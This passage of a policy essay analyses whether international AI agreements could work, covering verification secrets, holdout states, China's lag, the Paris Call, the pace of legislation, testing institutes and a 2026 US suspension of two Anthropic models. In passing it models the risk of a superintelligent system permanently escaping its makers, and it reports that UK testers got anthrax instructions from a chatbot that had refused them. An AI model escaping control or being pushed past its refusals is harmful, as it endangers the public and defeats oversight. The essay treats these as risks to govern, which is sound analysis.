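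In Gan's model, two rivals can keep exactly the same distance between their AI systems and still become less secure, because each could cross that distance faster over time. This happens only because compute grows. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cap chip production, which would slow or even stop this process.

### When inspection reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but inspectors also learn things that a rival can use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, centres its explanation on this problem. A state will sign only if it can see enough of its rival's weapons to know that the rival is complying. But the same information may show where those weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement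 is possible, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 looks like a counterexample. The Americans and Soviets agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty had inspectors, who counted missiles at declared bases, watched soldiers destroy them and could return at short notice for 13 years.

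Yet both sides limited what the inspectors could see. Washington had earlier asked for the right to visit almost any suspicious site, but backed away once Moscow became willing to accept intrusive inspections, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived outside the gate, measured large loads as they left and could X-ray them to tell the two missiles apart, but had no general right to walk around the factory. The complete ban also made verification easier, because a single banned missile was proof of cheating and neither side needed to know exactly how many the other had.

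The treaty therefore supports Coe and Vaynman more than it contradicts them. The two governments reached an agreement once they found a way to check it without revealing much.

The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons followed the same pattern over a longer time. In 1972 the two countries relied on satellites and promised not to hide from them. They froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit warheads, which were not visible to satellites. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile. They didn't let inspectors look at the front of a missile and count the warheads until the START treaty of 1991, and even then the hosts could cover the warheads to conceal their design. START's successor, New START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired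 in February 2026. None of these treaties limited the warheads in storage, which inspectors could have counted only by entering some of the most secret sites in either country.

Nuclear inspectors could also miss some cheating without much harm, which might not be true of AI inspectors. When there were many thousands of warheads, a few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. Delay was also less dangerous. In 2014, long after the inspections had ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty, but it withdrew only in 2019. If states had only months to respond to cheating on AI limits, five years of accusations would be too long.

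AI inspections would also expose more valuable secrets. A rival learns very little from a missile's serial number, but it could learn how to train the same model from a detailed record of a training run. If it stole the model itself, it would catch up immediately. An enemy could also use a precise list of data centres to choose what to bomb or sabotage. Even evaluators whom a company invites meet this problem, and two rival armies would presumably share less. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

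In Gan's example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and an agreement can't begin if that cost rises above 47. Exposing secrets would therefore prevent an agreement if each country valued the secrets it exposed at three quarters of what it paid for monitoring.

The data centre that both sides trust could serve the same purpose as the covers on the warheads by rerunning declared work in secret and revealing only whether the result matched. Both governments would have to examine every part of it for hidden flaws, including chips that one of them may have designed. Until engineers have built one that can withstand a state's best hackers, inspectors can learn the most while revealing the fewest secrets by counting chips and confirming that they are switched off. A complete halt would therefore be the easiest limit to verify, as a complete ban was for missiles. It would also require both sides to give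 up the most, because the chips that train new models also run the ones people already use.

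## What happens if some refuse to join?

The fourth premise is that states that refuse to join an AI agreement will eventually comply, or that the members can contain them. Inspectors can check only the states that let them in. A state that stays out is safer because the members limit their AI development, and it also gains ground on them.

### Why a treaty can stop growing at three members

No world government can force a state to sign a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) worked out how many members such a treaty can have. In his model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to hold back, and the outsiders do whatever suits them best.

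Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each country that holds back loses 1 unit of benefit but gives every country 0.4, including itself and any outsiders. No country would hold back alone, since it would lose 1 to gain 0.4. But if all ten hold back, each gains 4 and loses 1, for a net gain of 3.

| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
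| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | (none left) |

A treaty with two members collapses, because each would lose 0.2 by honouring it. With three members, each gets 0.2. If one left, the other two would leave too, and the one that left first would get 0, so all three stay. A fourth member would get 0.6, but if it left, the other three would carry on and it would get 1.2, so it leaves. The treaty therefore ends up with three members, and the ten countries together gain 9 of a possible 30.

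The members hold back only if their number exceeds the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, which is 2.5 here, so the treaty stops growing at three members. If the benefit were only 0.15, the treaty would have seven members, but restraint by all ten states would then be worth just 0.5 to each. Barrett concludes that states can sustain very wide cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. Each state would also prefer to stay out while others join, so they may all wait for others to sign first.

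In the model, agreements between two countries are more likely to hold. If mutual restraint benefits both, neither can free ride, because as soon as one leaves, the other stops holding back. This is a good argument for starting with the United States and China, as long as no third country can build dangerous AI soon.

States always keeping their word doesn't help much, because international law requires them to obey only the treaties they have chosen to sign. In one version of the model, Barrett assumed that every member complies, and the number of members stayed the same when the cost of restraint didn't depend on how many others joined.

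Real treaties are larger than the simple model predicts. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and that more than three quarters have over five. Some treaties require little of their members. For example, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol. Others reward members or penalise outsiders, which the model leaves out. The model also treats all countries as identical, although a treaty without the United States or China would do far less about AI than one without Portugal.

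### When one careless party is enough

In the ten-country example, every country's restraint adds the same amount of safety, so the three members still reduce the danger. With other dangers, everyone's safety depends on whoever is least careful. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an island whose residents each build the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. In a storm, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

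Free riding is less of a problem on this island. A resident who doesn't build floods her own house along with everyone else's, so if all the others build, she will want to build too. But a single resident who thinks the sea will never rise can make the wall useless for everyone, and neighbours who expect her not to build have no reason to build either.

AI poses both kinds of danger:

| Danger | Whose restraint matters most | Effect of one small holdout |
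|---|---|---|
| Minor accidents, such as the break-ins of summer 2026 | Everyone's, since each developer adds its own accidents | Small |
| Progress too fast for institutions to follow | The leaders', since others learn from them | Small at first |
| Help with making a biological weapon | The developer with the least guarded model that can give it | One release may be enough |
| Permanent loss of control over a superintelligent system | The least careful developer able to build one | One failure may be enough |

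Careful developers can lose control of their systems too, so the risk doesn't depend only on the least careful one. Suppose ten developers can each build a system that might escape permanently. Nine of them run a 1% risk and the tenth runs a 20% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 27%. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers lowers that chance only to about 24%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 18%. An agreement that only the nine joined would therefore do little to reduce the overall risk.

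Defences can make a holdout less dangerous. If the leaders use their best models to repair software and prepare vaccines, a model that would have been dangerous in January may do much less harm in December. The danger therefore depends heavily on how long a holdout takes to reach the level at which the leaders stopped.

### How quickly a laggard catches a leader that has stopped

Gan's model of secret breakouts also covers a follower that openly refuses to stop. As before, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning it picks up what the leader has already discovered, and the rest comes from its own research.

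The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it gradually runs out of things to copy. In a simplified version, it at first covers one month's worth of progress each month, 0.8 from the leader's discoveries and 0.2 from its own research. When it has closed half the gap, only half as much is left to learn from the leader, so it covers 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 months' worth each month. Just before it catches up, it covers barely more than 0.2.

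Gan derived the 81% from the lag and the catch-up time, which are only judgements, and nobody has measured it. With the same catch-up time, the simplified version would give a diffusion share of 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight months.

If the leader is about 12 months ahead, it could pause alone for a year without losing its lead. In the model, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The follower's cooperation becomes valuable after the first year, because a joint pause can continue, and 24 months of it lowers the chance to 7%.

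However, these figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish its AI somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower still finishes its own system, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. The leader's care then achieves very little, because the follower is still taking too little care.

A leader that slows down without stopping must devote at least 0.86% of its compute to capability research to keep its lead indefinitely. The common rule for three laboratories in Gan's domestic model allowed only 0.06%, so a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. With ordinary spending on safety, the leader's best fixed share for capability research is 2.5%. The chance of catastrophe is then 57%, of which the follower's systems account for 33 percentage points.

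Some domestic rules backfire in the model. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% when no rival exists, but it raises the global danger from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader mainly towards the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. Even if the numbers are only illustrative, the result is a warning that a US rule can look good because its designers did not account for China.

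### How far behind the real followers are

Estimates of China's lag range from almost nothing to most of a year. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by May, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Based on DeepSeek's own results, the lag was about two months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

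Other reports say the gap has practically disappeared. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that it had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On a software test that CAISI kept private, the models scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, and a lead of a few percentage points on an easy test may represent many months of work. CAISI belongs to one side of the race, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's.

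Harder tests had a similar effect in the autumn. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding more private tests and real engineering tasks. A Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot had ranked fourth in the world on the old index, but on the new one the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, compared with the leader's 65.

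Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a separate problem. Epoch AI found in May that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. If the leaders stopped today, anyone with enough chips might therefore be able to run an equally capable model within a year. Catching up would probably take longer than four months, because open-weight developers would run out of things to copy from the leaders. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards.

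The US government and American AI companies are trying to slow Chinese developers. US chip controls limit those developers' compute, now including what they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says both measures are delaying Chinese releases.

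*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the launch could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). These accounts rely on unnamed sources and mostly concern delays that haven't happened yet. The chip curbs and the distillation crackdown also arrived together, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

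Gan's model suggests that copying matters more, at least for a follower that depends on it so heavily:

| Measure against the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can keep its lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Halving the growth of its research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Slowing its own research by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
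| Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader | 14.9 months | 18% |

The first two measures roughly represent chip controls. The third represents better protection of the leader's methods. This is broader than blocking distillation, because knowledge also spreads through published papers and people who change jobs. The best of these measures adds only about three months. Gan doesn't estimate their costs.

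Followers may also learn to progress without copying the leader. 祁 argues that the American measures force Chinese companies to rely more on their own compute, data and original methods. In Gan's model, a follower 6 months behind catches a halted leader in 6 months instead of 12 if it has replaced all its copying with its own research. Blocking distillation could therefore widen China's lag now but leave the United States with less time if it later wanted to pause.

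Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three leading ones. When a danger depends on the least careful developer, the number of developers matters as much as how far behind they are. Beijing would have to restrain all of China's, including some that are little known abroad.

### The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

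Two treaties show how states have dealt with holdouts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What members give up | Ozone-destroying chemicals, in stages | Nuclear weapons, except for five states that had tested one before 1967 |
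| What poorer or weaker members get | Extra time and money | Help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of talks on disarmament |
| What outsiders lose | Trade in the chemicals and some products containing them | Much nuclear trade, though with exceptions |
| Holdouts | None today | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan |
| Withdrawals | None | North Korea, 2003 |

The Montreal Protocol forbade its members to trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders. The ten-country example shows why this can work. Once three or more countries are holding back, another country gains 0.6 by staying out. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.1. With six members, the total cost only equals the gain from staying out, but with seven it pays to join, and the last three countries then do so. To get past such a threshold, the protocol was to take effect only after ratification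 by at least eleven states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

Payments persuaded some of the others. China and India had stayed out, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Payments could work here too. If nine countries are holding back, the tenth needs a little over 0.6 to join them, and its restraint is worth 3.6 to the other nine, so they could pay it that much and still gain.

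Copying the rules for AI wouldn't necessarily bring the same success. Barrett points out that the benefit of banning these chemicals was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The members had to bring in the poorer countries and prevent production from moving abroad, but they didn't have to persuade the leading powers to give up something they badly wanted. Manufacturers also had substitutes or could develop them fairly soon.

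Nuclear weapons resemble advanced AI more closely in this respect, because states believe their survival may depend on having them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, together with the alliances and threats around it, has probably achieved a lot. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons, though Israel has never admitted it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

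North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exposed a weakness in its rules. A member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so a state can build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave legally. The same clause in an AI agreement would be risky if a party that left could catch up within a few months with a leading developer that had halted its work.

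The members also found it hard to keep punishing a useful holdout. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control such sales. The United States later wanted closer ties with India, and in 2008 it urged the group to exempt India from its main restriction, which the group did. India got much of what the treaty offers its members while keeping its weapons.

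Whether this record is encouraging depends on the kind of danger. The world has lived with four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty for two decades, partly because other states can deter them from using their weapons. A state can't deter an AI system that has escaped its makers. If one careless developer of superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, a treaty that four countries refuse to join could fail completely.

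### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced a declaration on AI safety. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

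The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, nevertheless took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer is on either list.

*Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) offers no money for joining and imposes no penalty for refusing. The developers that signed committed to having ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agreed to work on common tests and share warnings about serious incidents. The signers did not promise to limit what they build. The declaration's priorities also differ slightly between versions. Élysée's text calls for immediate results in verification, but the same sentence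 in the Canadian version omits that word.

In Barrett's model, countries stay out of a treaty because restraint is expensive. That can't be the main reason here, since the Paris Call requires so little. Several of the absent companies had already made similar promises elsewhere:

| | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
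| Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Signed | Not among the signers |
| Microsoft | Attended but did not sign | Signed |

Companies may have cared about who was asking. An American firm has more to gain from pleasing the White House than from pleasing Macron, and the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. France has also been selective about what it joins. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign.

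A party that hasn't signed may still accept some limits. But the Paris Call remains open to new signers, and if the two leading AI powers won't join an agreement that requires almost nothing of them, it is hard to see this kind of declaration leading to a much stricter one.

### What could move a holdout

Members of an AI agreement could offer newcomers access to their best models, chips for running them, and help with safety, and deny these to everyone else. This would be a strong incentive for a country with no leading developer of its own, but a weaker one for China, which builds its own models and increasingly its own chips.

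The offer also carries a risk that the Montreal fund did not. Money for a new refrigerator factory doesn't help a country make more of the banned chemicals, but chips that run a model can also train one. Members could reduce this risk by keeping the chips in their own data centres and selling access. The newcomer would then depend on foreigners who could cut it off, so it might prefer to stay out.

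Denying chips to a holdout doesn't require its consent, but it works slowly. It limits future purchases but doesn't remove the chips the country already has. It also gives the country a reason to build up its own chip industry, which would leave the agreement's members with less to withhold. Denial therefore seems more useful for delaying a holdout by months than for forcing a determined government to sign.

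The most extreme proposal is to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly or attack it with malware, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. The threat of this would deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already roughly in this position.

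The threat of attack has the advantage that it can work without the holdout signing an agreement. It could also restrain a country that is ahead as well as one that is behind, since China could sabotage an American project. But the attacker has to know where the project is and how far it has progressed, which is at least as hard for a saboteur to find out as for an inspector. An attack also can't eliminate a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

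Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme that lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Such delays might be more useful in AI, where a few months matter. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could start the kind of war that the threat is supposed to prevent, so a government might doubt that its rival would ever attack.

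### The laggards' complaint

Countries that are behind can reasonably object that a limit stopping everyone where they stand makes the current ranking permanent, and that the leaders are the ones proposing it. India made the same objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Those five promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, but more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons.

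The complaint matters even to someone who doesn't care about fairness, because a follower that expects little from an agreement has less reason to keep it. In Gan's main example, the two countries expect equal shares of control over the future, and an agreement can last until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, it can last only until month 10.8, and if the leader expects 60%, only until month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, it can last until month 25.7.

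One answer is to agree on a limit to how capable AI can become and let everybody advance to it. The leader would stop there while the others caught up, much as the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply. China would have less reason to complain, but the agreement would be more fragile. If the two countries are equal in capability and compute, and a 12-month lead would be decisive, Gan's agreement can last until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, it can't begin. More developers would also be just below the dangerous level, and the least careful of them could cross it.

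The leaders could instead offer laggards a larger share of what AI produces, such as medicines or income, or a say in how people use it. This would make an agreement more attractive without bringing the laggards closer to the line, so it wouldn't shorten the time available to respond to cheating. But the laggards would have to give up their chance of catching up now for benefits that might arrive years later, when the leaders would need their cooperation much less.

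## Can governments act before a dangerous model is in use?

A treaty on AI can only be as strong as its member governments' ability to act at home. The fifth premise is that governments can act before a dangerous model is in use. To do that, officials need the knowledge to recognise such a model, the authority to stop it, the will to use that authority, and the speed to act before the developer deploys it.

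Most governments lack at least one of the things they would need to act before a dangerous model is in use. Britain has some of the best testers in the world, but they can't order a company to do anything. The European Commission can restrict a model, but getting that power took more than five years. In June 2026 the US government got two leading models switched off in a single evening, but they had already been on sale for three days.

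Even a government that acts the day before a release may be too late, because developers use new models in their own research first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why governments find it hard to time their rules. When a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

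The European Union ran into the first half of the dilemma. When the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people used them for, such as hiring or policing. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later. Legislators had to add those rules to a bill already well into the legislative process.

Anthropic had similar trouble with rules it wrote for itself. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than a legislature can. This is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which make developers publish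 their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use what they learned to write more precise rules.

Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. But the plan works only if there is time for the second round of rules. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived and worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

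The second half of the dilemma works differently for AI than for most technologies. A carmaker needs months to recall a million cars, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. Doing so is hard because many customers and investors would object. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the last easy time to act on one is just before its release.

### How long the laws took

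| | Proposed | Adopted or signed | First duties for frontier developers | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026: Commission can enforce them |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | |
| Illinois, SB 315 | By early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2028: yearly independent audits |

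The EU took 51 months to go from a proposal to its first duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and another 12 before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

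California took only 12 months, but it had a head start because its legislature had already passed a stricter bill by the same senator, SB 1047, in 2024, which the governor vetoed. If we count from that bill, California took almost two years, about as long as New York.

The faster laws also require less. The three state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. No developer needs a state's permission to release a model. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois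 audits as the first that any state has required.

The dates in a law can change even after it passes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These duties are separate from those for frontier models. A month later President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

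Developers moved much faster in 2026. Anthropic went from thinking Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release to selling a version with safeguards, Fable 5, in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. By November Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). All three companies therefore released new frontier models between the signing of the Illinois law and the date its first duties begin.

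This comparison is slightly unfair to legislators, who don't have to pass a new law for each model. California's law has covered every new frontier model since January. The delay matters when officials need a new power to deal with a new danger. If a state had begun writing a law when Anthropic first held back Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, and had moved at California's speed, the first duties would begin in the spring of 2027, several generations of models later. A government that already had the power could have acted in days, so having the powers beforehand matters more than how fast a parliament can work.

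International law is slower still. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The Council of Europe's AI convention mostly states general principles, yet it took over two years to negotiate before opening for signature in September 2024. Guterres is asking a larger group, including a US government that opposes global regulation, to agree on something harder in half the time. Countries might agree on a text by November 2027 if it demands little, but enforceable limits by then seem very unlikely.

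### What public institutes can test, and when

Governments get most of their first-hand knowledge of frontier models from three bodies. The UK government set up its institute in 2023 because it believed states can't regulate AI well until they understand it better. The US centre, called CAISI until recently, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission.

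| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Tests before release | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Power to demand a test | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |
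| Power to stop a model | None | None of its own | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Models used only internally | If the developer offers them | If the developer offers them | Lawyers disagree |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped for testing and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) calls it a model for other countries and describes four of its experts using a custom algorithm to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot that had refused to give them.

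The United States has most of the leading AI developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Reports differ on how much less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute gets almost six times as much as the centre. The two reports seem to use different figures for the American budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives the centre's operating budget as $15 million, and the British figure of £66 million is worth about six times that.

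Testing budgets matter because a cheap test can understate what a model can do. The British institute has warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing the testers pay for, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who runs a model for an hour may report that it can't break into a system, even though a criminal could break in by running the same model for a week.

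The American centre has still had extensive access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to learn what someone who stole the model could do with it.

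But the centre depends on the administration's goodwill as well as the companies'. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that politics might now influence the findings. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre money and attention. Both could happen, and while an official who finds something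 alarming can now reach the White House quickly, Congress and other governments may never hear of it.

None of the three bodies has a clear right to test a model before its developer starts using it internally. The British and American agreements can cover unreleased models, but the developer chooses which ones to offer. The EU's AI Act covers models that a company places on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests that led to the summer's break-ins, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

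The Commission may soon test that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It has some grounds for doing so. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training ends. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for risk assessment during development. But a duty to notify doesn't let officials delay a model until they have tested it.

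California has gone furthest in regulating models that developers use internally. Large developers there must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. A summary may arrive weeks after staff began using a model, and the state has no testers of its own to check it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

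The best evidence that a government can act quickly comes from the United States, although its administration had seemed unlikely to do so. On 21 May 2026, Trump refused to sign an order on AI security hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed an order on 2 June, which BGR, a lobbying firm, calls a scaled-back version. But an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

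The June order created the voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. It also had the National Security Agency run classified tests of models' hacking ability, as Ropes & Gray (2026) explain. Alston & Bird, another law firm, note that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licences or permits for AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by name. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company couldn't check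 its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

Commerce's legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. According to Just Security, officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

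It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users receive only Fable's answers, not its weights or code, and that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few listed countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a ban on all foreigners.

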